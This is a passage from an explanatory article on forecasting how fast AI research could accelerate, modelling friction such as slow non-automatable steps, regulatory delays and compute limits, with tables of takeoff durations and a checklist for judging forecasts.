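1 ÷ S = p × S + (1 − p) ÷ 10^F

In the last equation S appears on both sides, because faster research creates more friction, which slows research down. Its solution is S = (√(a² + 4p) − a) ÷ (2p), where a is (1 − p) ÷ 10^F.

| Friction | Takeoff if p starts at 20% | Final speed-up | Takeoff if p starts at 50% | Final speed-up |
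|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking | 19.3 months | 10 times | 21.1 months | 10 times |
| Constant | 21.2 months | 3.6 times | 25.1 months | 1.8 times |
| Growing | 24.0 months | 2.0 times | 27.2 months | 1.4 times |

All three rows look the same on the first day, so a forecaster can use a company's current records to find p but not to determine which row applies. The forecaster needs at least two measurements of how long the slow steps take, made while AI was improving, to determine the row.

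The rows would differ much more if AI went far beyond TED-AI. With constant friction, the speed-up cannot exceed 1 ÷ p, which is fivefold if p is 20%. With growing friction, the limit is 1 ÷ √p, or about 2.2-fold. With shrinking friction, there is no limit once AI has taken over every slow step. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the elasticities in a feedback loop can fall as bottlenecks tighten, and this happens even with constant friction. With p at 20%, making AI 1% faster at the steps it can do speeds up research by 0.8% at the start of takeoff and by 0.3% at the end.

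#### Rules that bind harder as progress speeds up

A regulator could create growing friction deliberately. The AI Futures Project suggests letting companies use AI for research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. In Gan's notation, with ℓ for the number of months:

pace of F = b × 2^(t/12) × 10^(F at month t − ℓ)

At month 9 of the baseline, a nine-month-old model would do research at 66% of the speed of the newest one. At month 18 the figure would be 15%, because AI improves so much in the last nine months. If the rule applied from the start, takeoff would last 25.6 months. This uses Gan's assumption that models from before the Automated Coder lie on the same curve, extended backwards. The AI Futures Project points out that the rule would have larger effects if takeoff is fast, so even people who doubt a fast takeoff might accept it.

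Other rules limit the delay they can cause. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a proposed framework under which CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, would have to evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed a deadline. Suppose CAISI can evaluate one model a month and developers submit two. After six months it has a backlog of six models, so a new submission faces a six-month wait. A three-month deadline would cap that wait at three months. A forecaster should use the shorter of the queue time and the deadline as the delay, and apply it only to releases, since a company could still use the model for its own research.

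### Common errors

#### Counting friction twice

A baseline usually includes some friction already. Gan defines full speed as what a company does with its usual division of computing power and no regulation. A forecaster can therefore add the delay from a new law to the 18 months without counting it twice, but adding time for the meetings and waits that companies have always had may double-count it.

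The tenfold speed-up raises the same problem. Gan assumes it for research as a whole, without dividing research into fast and slow steps. By Amdahl's law, a tenfold speed-up overall is possible only if less than 10% of research time never speeds up. A p of 20% therefore contradicts the tenfold figure, unless that figure is taken to apply only to the steps AI can do.

The safest approach is to add only the difference between expected future friction and the friction during the period used to estimate the trend. If a company's approvals took four weeks during that period and a new rule will make them take ten, the forecast should include six extra weeks. The same applies to models fitted to recent events, such as the simulations that Lifland and colleagues filtered to match the estimated pace in November 2026.

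#### Treating frictions as independent

Separately, the fixed 20% adds 3.2 months to the baseline and the six-month halt adds 5.2, a total of 8.4. Together they add 7.9, because the company has more research left after the halt and so gains more from the chips it received in the meantime. The delay also raises the chance of being stopped. At 2% a month, 59% of paths avoid being stopped over the resulting 25.9 months, compared with 70% in the baseline.

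Frictions can also have a common cause. Suppose a forecast includes a six-month halt to research and a six-month delay in chip supply that would hold up research for another six months, each with a probability of 30%. If the two are independent, there is a 9% chance of both and a 49% chance of neither. If public anger causes both, so that they always occur together, those chances rise to 30% and 70%. The average delay is 3.6 months in each case, but a full year's delay is more than three times as likely when the cause is shared. Simulations that draw each friction independently therefore underestimate the chances of both a smooth takeoff and a badly delayed one when frictions share a cause.

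#### Using one delay for every outcome

Even within capability takeoff, a friction doesn't delay every level of capability equally. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, measures the delay at each level separately, since a rival could overtake at any of them. The table does this for two levels. Its last row uses another AI Futures Project proposal, under which companies must spend 70% of their compute on customers and 25% on published safety research. That leaves 5% for capability research, plus an assumed spillover from safety research worth another 5%, compared with 50% in the baseline. With an elasticity of 0.5, research then runs at √(10 ÷ 50), or 45% of its baseline speed.

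| Friction | Halfway point | End of takeoff | Length of the second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 15.1 | Month 18.0 | 2.9 months |
| 20% of research time never speeds up | Month 16.4 | Month 21.2 | 4.8 months |
| Six-month halt at the halfway point | Month 15.1 | Month 23.2 | 8.1 months |
| Research uses nine-month-old models | Month 19.6 | Month 25.6 | 6.0 months |
| Capability research gets a tenth of computing power | Month 24.5 | Month 28.2 | 3.7 months |

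The limit on computing power delays the end of takeoff the most, but leaves the second half almost as short as before. That matters to anyone who wants more time with the most capable systems, and the AI Futures Project gives it as a reason to prefer limits based on risk. A forecast that reported only a "ten-month delay" would not show how short the second half remains.

Each real-world outcome also needs its own delay. Progress in physical technology, Cotra's measure, depends on laboratories and factories, and GDP depends on adoption across the whole economy. A forecast of cyberattacks, however, may need almost no delay.

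#### Adding friction until the answer looks reasonable

Someone who finds 18 months implausibly short can get any answer between 18 and 30 months by choosing p. Setting p to 41%, for example, gives 24 months. A forecast made this way only reflects the forecaster's original feeling about the date, even though it looks like a calculation.

To avoid this, a forecaster can set each friction from records such as approval times before running the model, and publish the result without friction next to the final one. Running the calculation backwards can also help examine a disagreement, by showing what a critic's forecast assumes. A critic who argues for 24 months should be willing to defend the claim that 41% of research time will never speed up. Changing p alone can't produce a forecast of five years, so a critic who argues for that must believe that capacity will grow more slowly, that the halts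 will be long, or that the capability range takes more research than the baseline assumes.

### A checklist for judging a forecast

- **What starts and ends the takeoff?** The forecast should name both milestones and say whether it concerns capability or impact.
- **Which numbers did the forecaster choose?** A chosen input can look like a result, like the 18 months here. Change each uncertain input in turn and see which ones move the date most.
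- **How much friction does the trend already include?** Look for the period that the data cover and how companies worked at the time. If the forecaster added ordinary delays on top, ask what will make them worse than before.
- **Where does each friction act?** A delay in hospitals shouldn't change the date of TED-AI unless the forecast explains how lost revenue or data would slow research in time to matter.
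- **Does the friction change as AI improves?** Ask for its size at the start and at the end of takeoff. A forecaster who keeps it constant should explain why neither AI nor competition will remove it, and one who lets it vanish should explain who will agree to drop the human steps.
- **What happens to the paths that stop?** The forecast should give the probability of a lasting halt separately from the dates for the paths that finish. It should also be clear whether the headline date assumes that nobody slows AI down, as the AI Futures Project's dates do.
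- **Could one event cause several of the delays?** If so, the range of dates should be wider than a model with independent frictions produces.
- **Do the capability figures match real work?** Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares task lengths at 80% success. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. The measures differ, so some gap is to be expected, and a constant gap would only shift the date. But Naam also finds that the gap is widening, which would mean that real capability is growing more slowly than the benchmark trend.
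- **How has the forecast changed before?** Revisions are not a bad sign if the forecaster traces them to particular parts of the model, as *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* did. A forecaster who changes the date without identifying the assumption that failed gives readers nothing to learn from.
- **What would change the friction estimate?** A useful answer names something that people can observe within a year or so, such as approval times at AI companies falling by half while their models improve.
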